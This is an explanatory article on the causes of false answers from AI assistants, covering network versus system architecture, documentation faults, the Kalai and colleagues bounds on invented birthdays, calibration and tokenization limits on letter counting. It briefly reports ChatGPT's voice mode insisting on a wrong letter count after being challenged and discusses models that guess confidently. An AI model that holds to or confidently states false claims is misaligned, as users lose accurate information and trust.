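# Why AI assistants give false or distorted answers: architecture, training, documents, prompts or interface

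## The parts of an AI assistant and the rival explanations of its false answers

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, and many companies run their own assistants for customers or staff. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants get a lot right, but they also cite court cases that never took place and announce films that aren't being made, in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. People who study or sell these systems disagree about which part is to blame, and each diagnosis calls for a different repair. A company that rewrites its help pages when the fault is in its search software spends money without fixing the false answers.

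### From the question to the screen

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks the assistant on its website whether they can return boots bought six weeks ago, and the assistant replies that the shop gives refunds for 60 days. *AI hallucinations* (Langlois, 2026) describes a real case much like this, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a bereavement-fare policy that the airline did not have. The customer took the airline to court and won.

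The customer types a question into the interface, the chat window with its buttons, links and warnings. The software behind the window then adds text that the customer does not see. It places the system prompt before the question. This is a set of instructions from the operator (here the shop), such as to be friendly and brief. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents, here the shop's help pages, and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The search often returns fragments of pages, so the model can receive a sentence about refunds without the heading that limited it to one country.

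Next the software splits the bundle into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. Most current models are transformers, which compare the input tokens with one another to determine which are relevant to what comes next. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. It generates the number "60" in the same way as the word "days". Since the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can produce 30 on one occasion and 60 on another. The answer then passes through any filters the operator has installed and returns to the interface, which displays it with or without a link to the policy.

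The probabilities come from training, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides into two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions, so it might follow the customer's question with a second customer's complaint. Post-training uses worked examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun describes one common version in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika. The model writes many answers, people rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to favour the kinds of answer that people rated highly.

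Post-training also affects how often a model abstains, for example by replying "I don't know", and this can greatly change how many false answers it gives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the Kalai paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong.

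### One word for many failures

OpenAI uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that does not exist, such as an invented court case. A distorted answer misstates, misattributes or slants a real source or fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model's summary says that the $2.1 billion beat expectations. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn that conventional accuracy checks can miss such distortions because the text around them is fluent and fits its context.

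People use "hallucination" for all of these. The word entered the field through machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and later writers used it for anything false about the world. These definitions can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might count it as correct.

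Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, complained in September 2025 that the word "hallucination" had become nearly worthless. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Caulfield had seen Google's AI search give a wrong verdict on a photograph. The wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that were themselves wrong. Willison agreed with Caulfield, having met the same problem in December 2024. Google's AI summary had given a plot and a release date for a film called *Encanto 2*, using details from a wiki where fans post ideas for sequels. Willison called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had done its job of summarizing the pages the search supplied. Willison accepted the objection and reclassified the error as a bug in Google's larger system, which ought to allow for bad sources.

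The *Encanto* episode shows the problem with using one word for every kind of error. Engineers who are told "the model hallucinated" will look for the fault in the network, which was summarizing faithfully, instead of in the search step that picked a fan wiki. The word also implies a cause, since a person who hallucinates has senses that normally track the world but have misfired. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects that ChatGPT's output never had such a tie to the world, even when it is true.

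Academic work has the same problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so themselves. Kim and colleagues propose sorting errors by asking the same question in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the fact but failed to use it. If none does, and none of the answers expresses doubt, the fact is probably absent or inaccessible, and the fix is likely to require outside information or retraining. In their trials, existing fixes worked far better on errors that rewording could correct. Of the 91 papers,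 15% had concluded that models need external knowledge, but most of those had never tried rewording.

### Two architectures and three documentation problems

"Architecture" is also ambiguous. Network architecture is the design of the neural network, such as the transformer and its division of text into tokens. System architecture is the software around the network, including request routing, retrieval, tools, memory and file handling, and the servers that run the model. If the network's design is at fault, the false answer should appear in whatever software the network runs in, but if the surrounding software is at fault, the same network should do better when a programmer reaches it by another route. In late 2024, for example, ChatGPT kept stopping with an error instead of printing certain names, among them David Mayer. Willison noted that OpenAI's programming interface printed them without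 trouble, which pointed to a fault in the consumer app.

People who blame "the architecture" often confuse the network's design with the design of the system around it. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) blames the transformer, arguing that it extends patterns of words and has no mechanism for detecting when its output departs from the facts. The main evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external checker that compares each proposed claim with a structured store of facts and makes the system abstain when the claim fails. The paper reports that the checker stopped every false answer in its tests. But the checker is part of the system architecture, and the transformer itself was unchanged. The result shows that a missing check lets falsehoods through, but not that a network of another design would have needed the check any less. MLOps Community's *Hallucinations in LLMs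 Are Not a Bug in the Data* (2026) is even less precise. It calls hallucination a feature of the architecture and denies that it is a training problem, then traces it to the goal of predicting the next token, which is a choice made in training.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), an earlier paper by Ackermann and Emanuilov, cites a theorem on the inevitability of hallucination to support the case against the transformer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents the theorem as covering every computable language model, whatever its design, so it is not evidence against the transformer in particular. The proof constructs a "ground truth" that contradicts the model somewhere, and any mismatch counts as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". OpenAI can therefore maintain that hallucinations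 are not inevitable, because models can abstain, without disputing the proof.

"Documentation problem" also covers several different faults. Documentation is the written material an assistant is expected to answer from, such as help pages, policies and manuals. The documents may be false or outdated. They may be missing, so that the network fills the gap with something likely. Or the right document may exist but the assistant misreads it, either because the search fetched the wrong passage or because the network garbled the right one. Correcting the facts on a page fixes a false document but doesn't prevent misreading. These faults can overlap, since Langlois argues that long pages on mixed topics make the search fail, in which case the writer of an accurate page has still contributed to the error.

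### Who blames what

LeCun is the most prominent critic of the network's design. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that developers can train a language model on common questions but never on the endless variety of unusual ones, where its answers become nonsense. LeCun proposes a different kind of network that learns abstract representations of the world and makes predictions within them. Ackermann and Emanuilov would keep the transformer and put a checker around it.

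Others attribute false answers to the text the network learned from. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list biased and incomplete training data among the main causes, reasoning that a model learns statistical associations from its data rather than verified facts. Gaps in the data matter as well as errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about nonexistent concepts, summarizes earlier findings that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining text. On this view, the remedy is to improve the data before training.

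In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), a team largely from OpenAI, attribute false answers to training goals and scoring. They argue that pretraining produces some false answers even from error-free text, for statistical reasons, and that false answers persist because the usual tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

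Technical writers and their suppliers blame the documents. Langlois holds that an assistant working from outdated or incomplete pages will confidently repeat what they say or fill in what is missing, and that the remedy is to keep the pages accurate, complete and well organized. The Content Wrangler's *Guess Who Gets Blamed When AI Coding Assistants Hallucinate*, a newsletter piece for technical writers, goes further in claiming that when a coding assistant invents a setting the software does not have, the fault often lies with unclear documentation, not the model. The piece describes no trial in which fixing the pages made the invented setting go away.

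Fewer writers blame prompts alone. Cossio puts prompt-related causes in a separate group, which includes a model's tendency to confirm whatever the user suggests, and *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* tries to determine how much of the problem comes from prompting and how much from the model. The proposed fix is to reword the prompt, for instance by telling the model to cite sources and admit uncertainty. Langlois expects this to make hallucinations rarer but not to end them. Willison makes the clearest case for blaming the software around the network, arguing from the *Encanto 2* example that Google's system should recognize searches for films that do not exist and take extra care with them.

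The remaining explanation is the interface. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the basic experience of using these products encourages people to mistake polished answers for correct ones. Caulfield wants platforms to nudge users to ask for the evidence for and against a claim, and Cossio lists interface features that show uncertainty and where a statement came from.

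Several of these diagnoses serve the commercial interests of the people who make them. Langlois is head of product marketing at Mintlify, which sells documentation software, and the guide recommends Mintlify. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which was founded to build the alternative to language models and had raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). Kalai and two of the three co-authors worked at OpenAI when their 2025 paper appeared, and a company that sells transformers would obviously prefer a fault that new scoring rules can fix. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a good reason to ask each of these people for experimental evidence.

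### What it means for a part to be the cause

The useful definition of cause for an experiment here is counterfactual: a part of the assistant is a cause of a false answer if changing that part alone would have changed the answer. "The answer" means what reaches the user, because otherwise the interface could never be a cause. Because the software picks tokens partly by chance, "would have changed" often means that the false answer would have become much rarer over many attempts.

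The shop's 60-day promise fits every explanation on offer, given a suitable history:

| Explanation | What happened in the shop | The change that removes the false promise |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | The network produced a likely number and had no mechanism for checking it | A network of another design, with the same training and software |
| Training data | The pretraining text held many shops' 60-day policies and few 30-day ones | More representative text |
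| Training rewards | The network had weak evidence for any number, and training had rewarded definite answers | Rewards for replying "I'm not sure" |
| False document | Last year's page, with its 60-day offer, was still online | Deleting the page |
| Missing document | No page gave the period, and the network filled the gap | Publishing the period |
| Misread document | The page gave 60 days to members and 30 to everyone else, and the network mixed them up | A network that reads the page correctly |
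| Instructions | The system prompt told the assistant to reassure customers and always give a definite answer | A prompt that permits doubt |
| System architecture | The search fetched the policy of the shop's branch abroad | A search limited to the right country |
| Interface | The full reply gave both periods, and the chat window showed only the first line | A window that shows the whole reply |

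The customer sees the same wrong promise in every row, and so does a manager reading the complaint.

The rows also do not exclude one another. Suppose last year's page is still online, the search fetches it, and nothing in the software compares the reply with the current policy. Either deleting the page or adding the comparison would have prevented the false promise, so both the old page and the missing check are causes. The old page triggers the error, and the missing check lets it through. The shop's engineers and writers can therefore truthfully blame each other. Researchers describe similar combinations inside the model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), basic limits and flawed data set a baseline rate of false answers, which training incentives then amplify. Lamba and colleagues also allow for faults that build on one another from data to training to use.

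The definition fails when two parts can each produce the same false answer. Suppose the old 60-day page also appeared many times in the network's pretraining data. If the shop deletes the page, the assistant still answers 60 days because of its training. If the shop instead keeps the page and switches to a network that was never trained on it, the search still supplies the 60 days. Changing either part alone doesn't correct the answer, so under the strict wording neither is a cause, although together they plainly are. Any method for finding the cause of a false answer must therefore allow for changing two parts at once.

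## Invented birthdays: false answers from error-free training data

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

A single false web page probably doesn't explain the three wrong dates, because a model that had learned a wrong date from one page would tend to repeat it. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would invent birthdays even if all its training text were true. If they are right, cleaning the data cannot prevent this kind of false answer.

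### The "Is it valid?" test

Pretraining aims to make a model match the probabilities of the whole range of text that people write, including true sentences missing from the training sample. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a false birthday, and neither does one that recites its (true) training documents word for word, but both are bad at this task. A model that matched the whole range perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take an impractical amount of text.

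To find out what happens to realistic models, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true sentences with an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is true. They call it "Is-It-Valid", and it works like this:

1. Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a person a birthday, and divide them into valid texts and errors.
2. Build a test. Half of it consists of valid texts, as often as they occur in real writing, and half consists of errors picked at random.
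3. Use the language model as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
4. Record how often the verdict is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues then prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of wrong verdicts:

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

- G is the share of the model's own output that is false.
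- M is the share of the test that it judges wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors. Since there are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, |V|/|E| is small.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold of 1/|E|.

The factor of two arises in each of the two ways the model can misjudge a text. First, it may accept an error. The model then writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Second, it may reject valid texts. Suppose it places 30% of real text below the threshold, which is 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can't fill much of that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so most of it must be false.

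One can check the formula by hand for a single person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Nothing in that text favors any date, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so M is 50%. Nothing lies above the threshold in either the real text or the model's output, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 100% minus 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses evenly is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

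### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

The argument depends on δ being small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement than this, since δ compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that knows nothing can meet it, because giving every plausible text the same probability makes δ zero.

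Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability. If the model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities up would reduce the penalty, so training would do that. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the penalty with respect to this scaling. When the penalty is at a minimum, the slope, and therefore δ, is zero.

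Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The theorem therefore applies most directly to base models. It does not show that a finished assistant must invent birthdays, because post-training can make a model less calibrated and more likely to abstain. Finished assistants still give false answers, though. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and received three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They attribute the false answers that survive post-training mainly to tests that reward guessing.

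### Facts that appear exactly once

Base models predict the capital of France in the same way as a birthday, but they rarely get the capital wrong because capitals appear many times in the training text. An ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

We can estimate how many facts the training text has missed by counting those that appear only once, using a method devised by Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears only once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday isn't in the set. A model can only guess those birthdays, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always guess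 wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

G ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. For birthdays, |E| is 364, the number of wrong dates for each person. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for random variation in the training sample.

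They also construct a calibrated model that nearly reaches this minimum. It memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, and its error rate is at most s − s/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N. With 20% of statements seen once and perfect calibration, the numbers come out as follows:

| | 10,000 birthday statements | 100 million birthday statements |
|---|---|---|
| Share seen once | 20% | 20% |
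| Deduction for 364 wrong dates | 0.55 points | 0.55 points |
| Deduction for the luck of the sample | 90.26 points | 1.46 points |
| Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | below zero, so no information | 18.0% |
| Maximum error rate for the constructed model | 32.9% | 20.1% |

For the larger set, the theorem puts the lowest achievable error rate between 18% and about 20%. For the smaller one it gives no minimum, and at this share of once-seen facts the minimum rises above zero only at about 330,000 statements. This doesn't make small training sets safe, because the lack of a minimum comes from the theorem's generous constants, which are the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 *Nature* version. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues derives the 35 by rounding up 6 ln 300, about 34.2. Miscalibration would lower the minimum further, by five percentage points for a δ of 0.05. Kalai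 and colleagues leave out all these deductions when they say that if 20% of facts are seen once, the model will make errors on at least 20% of the facts. The 20% is also hypothetical, since they don't estimate the share for any real body of text.

Training cannot depend on a birthday that is missing from the data, so the proof can treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. No learning method can predict the result of that draw.

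Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. Suppose writers answer a certain kind of question 70% of the time and write "I don't know" the other 30%. A calibrated model learns the same proportions, so when it has never seen the answer to such a question, it still guesses 70% of the time.

### How realistic the premises are

The second bound assumes that the right answers follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a picture. Many real facts are partly predictable. A person's first name gives some indication of the decade they were born in, though not the day. The bound builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which treated all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. According to *Innovation*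 (2026), the earlier work also covered a milder case, in which some unseen statements are more likely than average to be true, by up to a fixed factor.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the argument to subjects where patterns make some unseen statements quite likely. There, a model's guesses include discoveries as well as falsehoods. If each plausible guess has an even chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one discovery for every falsehood among them. They trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, varying the share of once-seen facts in the training data. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on a larger share of once-seen facts made more discoveries.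 That share is therefore better understood as a measure of how much a model will guess. How many of the guesses are false depends on how much pattern the subject has, and nearly all guesses about birthdays are false.

The theorem also assumes that each fact is written in only one way, such as with a fixed date format, and that training questions come in the same proportions as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic. They expect more errors when either assumption fails. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also does not explain every invented fact. Book and article references tend to appear in many places, so few should occur only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for fabricating them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model may be the cause, since a network stores titles less reliably than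 a database. Their first bound allows for this, because a model can also misclassify texts when its design suits the task badly, as with counting letters.

### Tests on controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first used bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the statements were repeated. As the share of statements that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The 50% figure is consistent with the theorem because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

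Next, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers on biographies of invented people, so no biography could be false. The share of facts that appeared once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again, the models made fewer false statements when that share was lower. Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating a small part of the data. In T5-Small, giving 5% of the examples ten times the weight near the end of training cut false output by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is good evidence that calibration plays a role, because the share of facts that appeared once had not changed.

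The theorem does not predict the effect of timing. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased false output in the two GPT-2 models, which instead benefited by 8–10% from early repetition. The T5 models use separate components to process input and generate output, while GPT-2 uses the same component for both. Miao and Kearns suggest that this difference in design explains the result, but the models also differ in other ways.

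The transformers in this study were small and old, and they were trained on the facts during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The study's independence is also limited, because the reviewers listed in the published *PNAS* version are A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala. This hardly matters for the bigram result, which is simple, but the claims about practical remedies would benefit from an independent test on a large pretrained model.

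### When the model has seen every fact

If every birthday appeared many times in the training data, none would be seen only once, and the theorem's minimum error rate would fall to zero. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that limited memory alone can still cause errors, even when every true fact appears in training, every other claim counts as false, and the model can reject any claim.

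Guo and Li prove that a model uses its memory most efficiently when it gives all true facts the same high confidence, gives that confidence to some fraction q of false claims too, and firmly rejects the rest. It is like a doorman who remembers only the guests' initials, and so admits every guest along with any stranger who shares them. The model needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 2 bits per fact, it accepts a quarter of false claims, and with 10 bits, about one in a thousand. Making the model more cautious does not help, because the accepted false claims have exactly the same confidence as the facts, so any cutoff that excludes them also excludes the facts.

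Guo and Li's experiments come close to this prediction. They trained tiny transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings. The models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and those with one parameter per string stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, and the excess was 14–22%. Both experiments used facts without patterns and asked for a confidence score, not a written answer, so we can't infer from them how often an assistant makes this mistake.

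Large models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that they use much of this capacity for grammar, reasoning and other regularities, because these improve their predictions more than birthdays do. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, formalize this competition and prove that when a model can store only a fixed amount of information, storing more about rules leaves less room for isolated facts. In their experiments, training on extra facts that followed from rules did not necessarily make a model better at recognizing the basic facts. This conflict was weaker in larger models.

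### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim, in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A variation makes each model wrong infinitely often.

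The mathematics is sound, but it does not show how often a model errs about the real world, including birthdays. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, adds that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the infinitely many errors cannot occur in practice. Xu also notes that a question often has more than one acceptable answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. On that view, persistent hallucinations result from flaws in the data or the algorithms rather than from a law of computation.

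Kalai and colleagues reply that models can abstain. Their example is a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that draw on an outside source of knowledge.

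This refutes the claim that false answers are inevitable, but a system that refuses nearly everything is of little use as an assistant. Bowen Xu objects that people want a machine to work out answers it has not memorized, and that any such step beyond past experience can go wrong. Abstaining well is also difficult. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. For isolated facts it has to do this one fact at a time, and Guo and Li show that models don't have enough memory for that task. They therefore see retrieval as a good remedy, since the facts no longer have to fit inside the network.

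### Dirty data and the transformer

Errors in the training text can still cause false answers. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause and cite studies in which models repeated falsehoods from their training data. They offer no theorem for it because the mechanism is obvious. A model that learns to match its training text will also match the false sentences in it. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that when one model writes training material for another, the first model's hallucinations pass to the second. The paper tries to prevent this by basing each fact to be memorized on a real Wikipedia passage.

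The theorem rules out dirty data as the whole explanation. If the training text never mentions a birthday, removing false sentences would not correct the answer. Lamba and colleagues blame biased and incomplete data, and incompleteness better explains this case. But completeness here means repeating obscure facts, which differs from correcting errors and sometimes conflicts with developers' routine practice of deleting duplicate passages from training text. Miao and Kearns conclude that such deletion is not always wise.

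The explanation does not depend on the transformer either. The proofs use only the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, so they cover any calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not require the model to predict one word at a time. The bigram experiment supports them, since its models contain no neural network and still produced more falsehoods as more facts appeared only once in the training data. Replacing the transformer, as LeCun proposes, would therefore not stop invented birthdays unless the new model also abstained or consulted a source when it lacked the fact.

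## Miscounted letters: what can be blamed on the network's design

Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK takes no obscure knowledge, since the question contains the word. The correct answer is 1, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

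Critics of the transformer have a better case with letter counting than with missing birthdays, because most current models receive text in a form that hides the letters.

### How tokens hide letters

Most developers build their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains using the word "strawberry". The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain in pieces. DeepSeek's software splits DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token has a number, which the network uses to look up a list of learned values. The number for EEP doesn't show which letters the token contains, so the network has to learn the spelling of each token indirectly, for example from training text that spells words out.

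The only D in DEEPSEEK is a token of its own, so V3 can't have missed it inside a longer token. V3 overcounted, which means it failed to establish that the other three tokens contain no D.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tokens on a related task, counting all the characters in a word. They tested eight open-weight models on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Without worked examples or written reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This fall alone doesn't prove that tokens cause the errors, because words with more tokens also tend to be longer. On spelling puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word length explained failures better than the number of tokens did.

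The random strings are better evidence. They break into more tokens than English words of the same length, so each token contains fewer letters, 1.9 on average against 3.2. If unfamiliar text or a large number of tokens caused the errors, the random strings should be harder. Larni and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in only 25 of 197 comparisons across their tasks, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25.

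### What R1's success shows

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the two models share a transformer design and a set of tokens. The design therefore didn't rule out a correct answer. The further training taught R1 to write out its steps. When it writes "D-E-E-P", each letter becomes a separate token that the network can use in the next step. Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poor model for this task. They also suggest that letter-counting questions may differ too much from the training text, but consider this less important because reasoning models answer them correctly.

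R1's success doesn't rule out the tokens as a cause, though. A network that received single characters might have counted the Ds without spelling the word first. Larni and colleagues cite two such networks, ByT5 and CANINE, that handle character tasks more robustly. So the tokens and the training can both contribute to the error.

Written reasoning doesn't always help either. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it. Increasing model size helped more consistently. With four worked examples, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters counted characters with 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% accuracy, respectively. If tokens imposed a fixed limit, accuracy would not rise like this as the network grows.

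### How current assistants do

*From Tokens To Agents* (March 2026) says the failure to count the Rs in "strawberry" lasted "until recently". That is fair for the strongest models, but products built on them still miscount letters. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could count the Rs in "strawberry". When a TechRadar journalist tried "cranberry" on GPT-5.5, it found two Rs instead of three (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple*, 2026). TechRadar suspected a fix for specific words, though one wrong answer isn't enough to show that. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview kept finding Ps in "Google".

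Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that ChatGPT's voice mode counted three Es in "seventeen" and stuck to that number after spelling the word aloud several times. The network's inability to see individual letters doesn't explain this error well, since the error persisted after the word was spelled out. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. The stronger model might well have counted correctly, in which case the error was due partly to the system architecture and partly to the network.

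Small open-weight models now do well on short words. In tests by Larni and colleagues, models with 27 billion parameters or more usually scored at least 90% on counting characters, finding a letter, recognizing palindromes and picking the longest string. They did much worse when they had to count many characters. Asked to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of 200 to 500 words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. A one-line program can do this perfectly, so an assistant that can run code has an easy way to avoid the problem.

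### When a design cannot represent the answer

Kalai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poor model. The first kind cannot represent the right answer however long it is trained, and only this limit is due to the network's design. The second kind could represent the answer, but training has left it with a bad fit.

Their theorem about invented birthdays extends to such limits. Suppose that even the best possible model of a given design misjudges some share of the "Is it valid?" test. Call this share opt. No training can push the rate of wrong verdicts below opt, so the earlier bound becomes:

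G ≥ 2 · opt − |V|/|E| − δ

As before, G is the share of the model's output that is false and δ measures its miscalibration. When there are several questions, |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any of them and |E| the smallest number of errors. If each question has exactly one right answer among C or more options and the model must choose one, a simpler bound holds:

G ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

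This version has no δ, so a model can't escape it by becoming less calibrated.

The trigram model, a standard language model of the 1980s and 1990s, shows what such a limit looks like. It predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give it two sentences to finish, with equal probability:

- "She lost it and was completely out of ..."
- "He lost it and was completely out of ..."

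The options are "her mind" and "his mind", and only one is right in each sentence. Both sentences end in "out of", and the trigram model can use only those two words, so it must treat the sentences identically. In the validity test, it classifies "her mind" the same way in the "She" sentence as in the "He" sentence, so it gets one of them wrong. The same is true of "his mind". The model therefore misclassifies half the test, which makes opt 1/2. With two options, the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one half.

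A direct calculation gives the same result. If the model writes "her" with probability p and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the sentence about the woman and p in the sentence about the man. The average is one half for any p, so more training text cannot change it.

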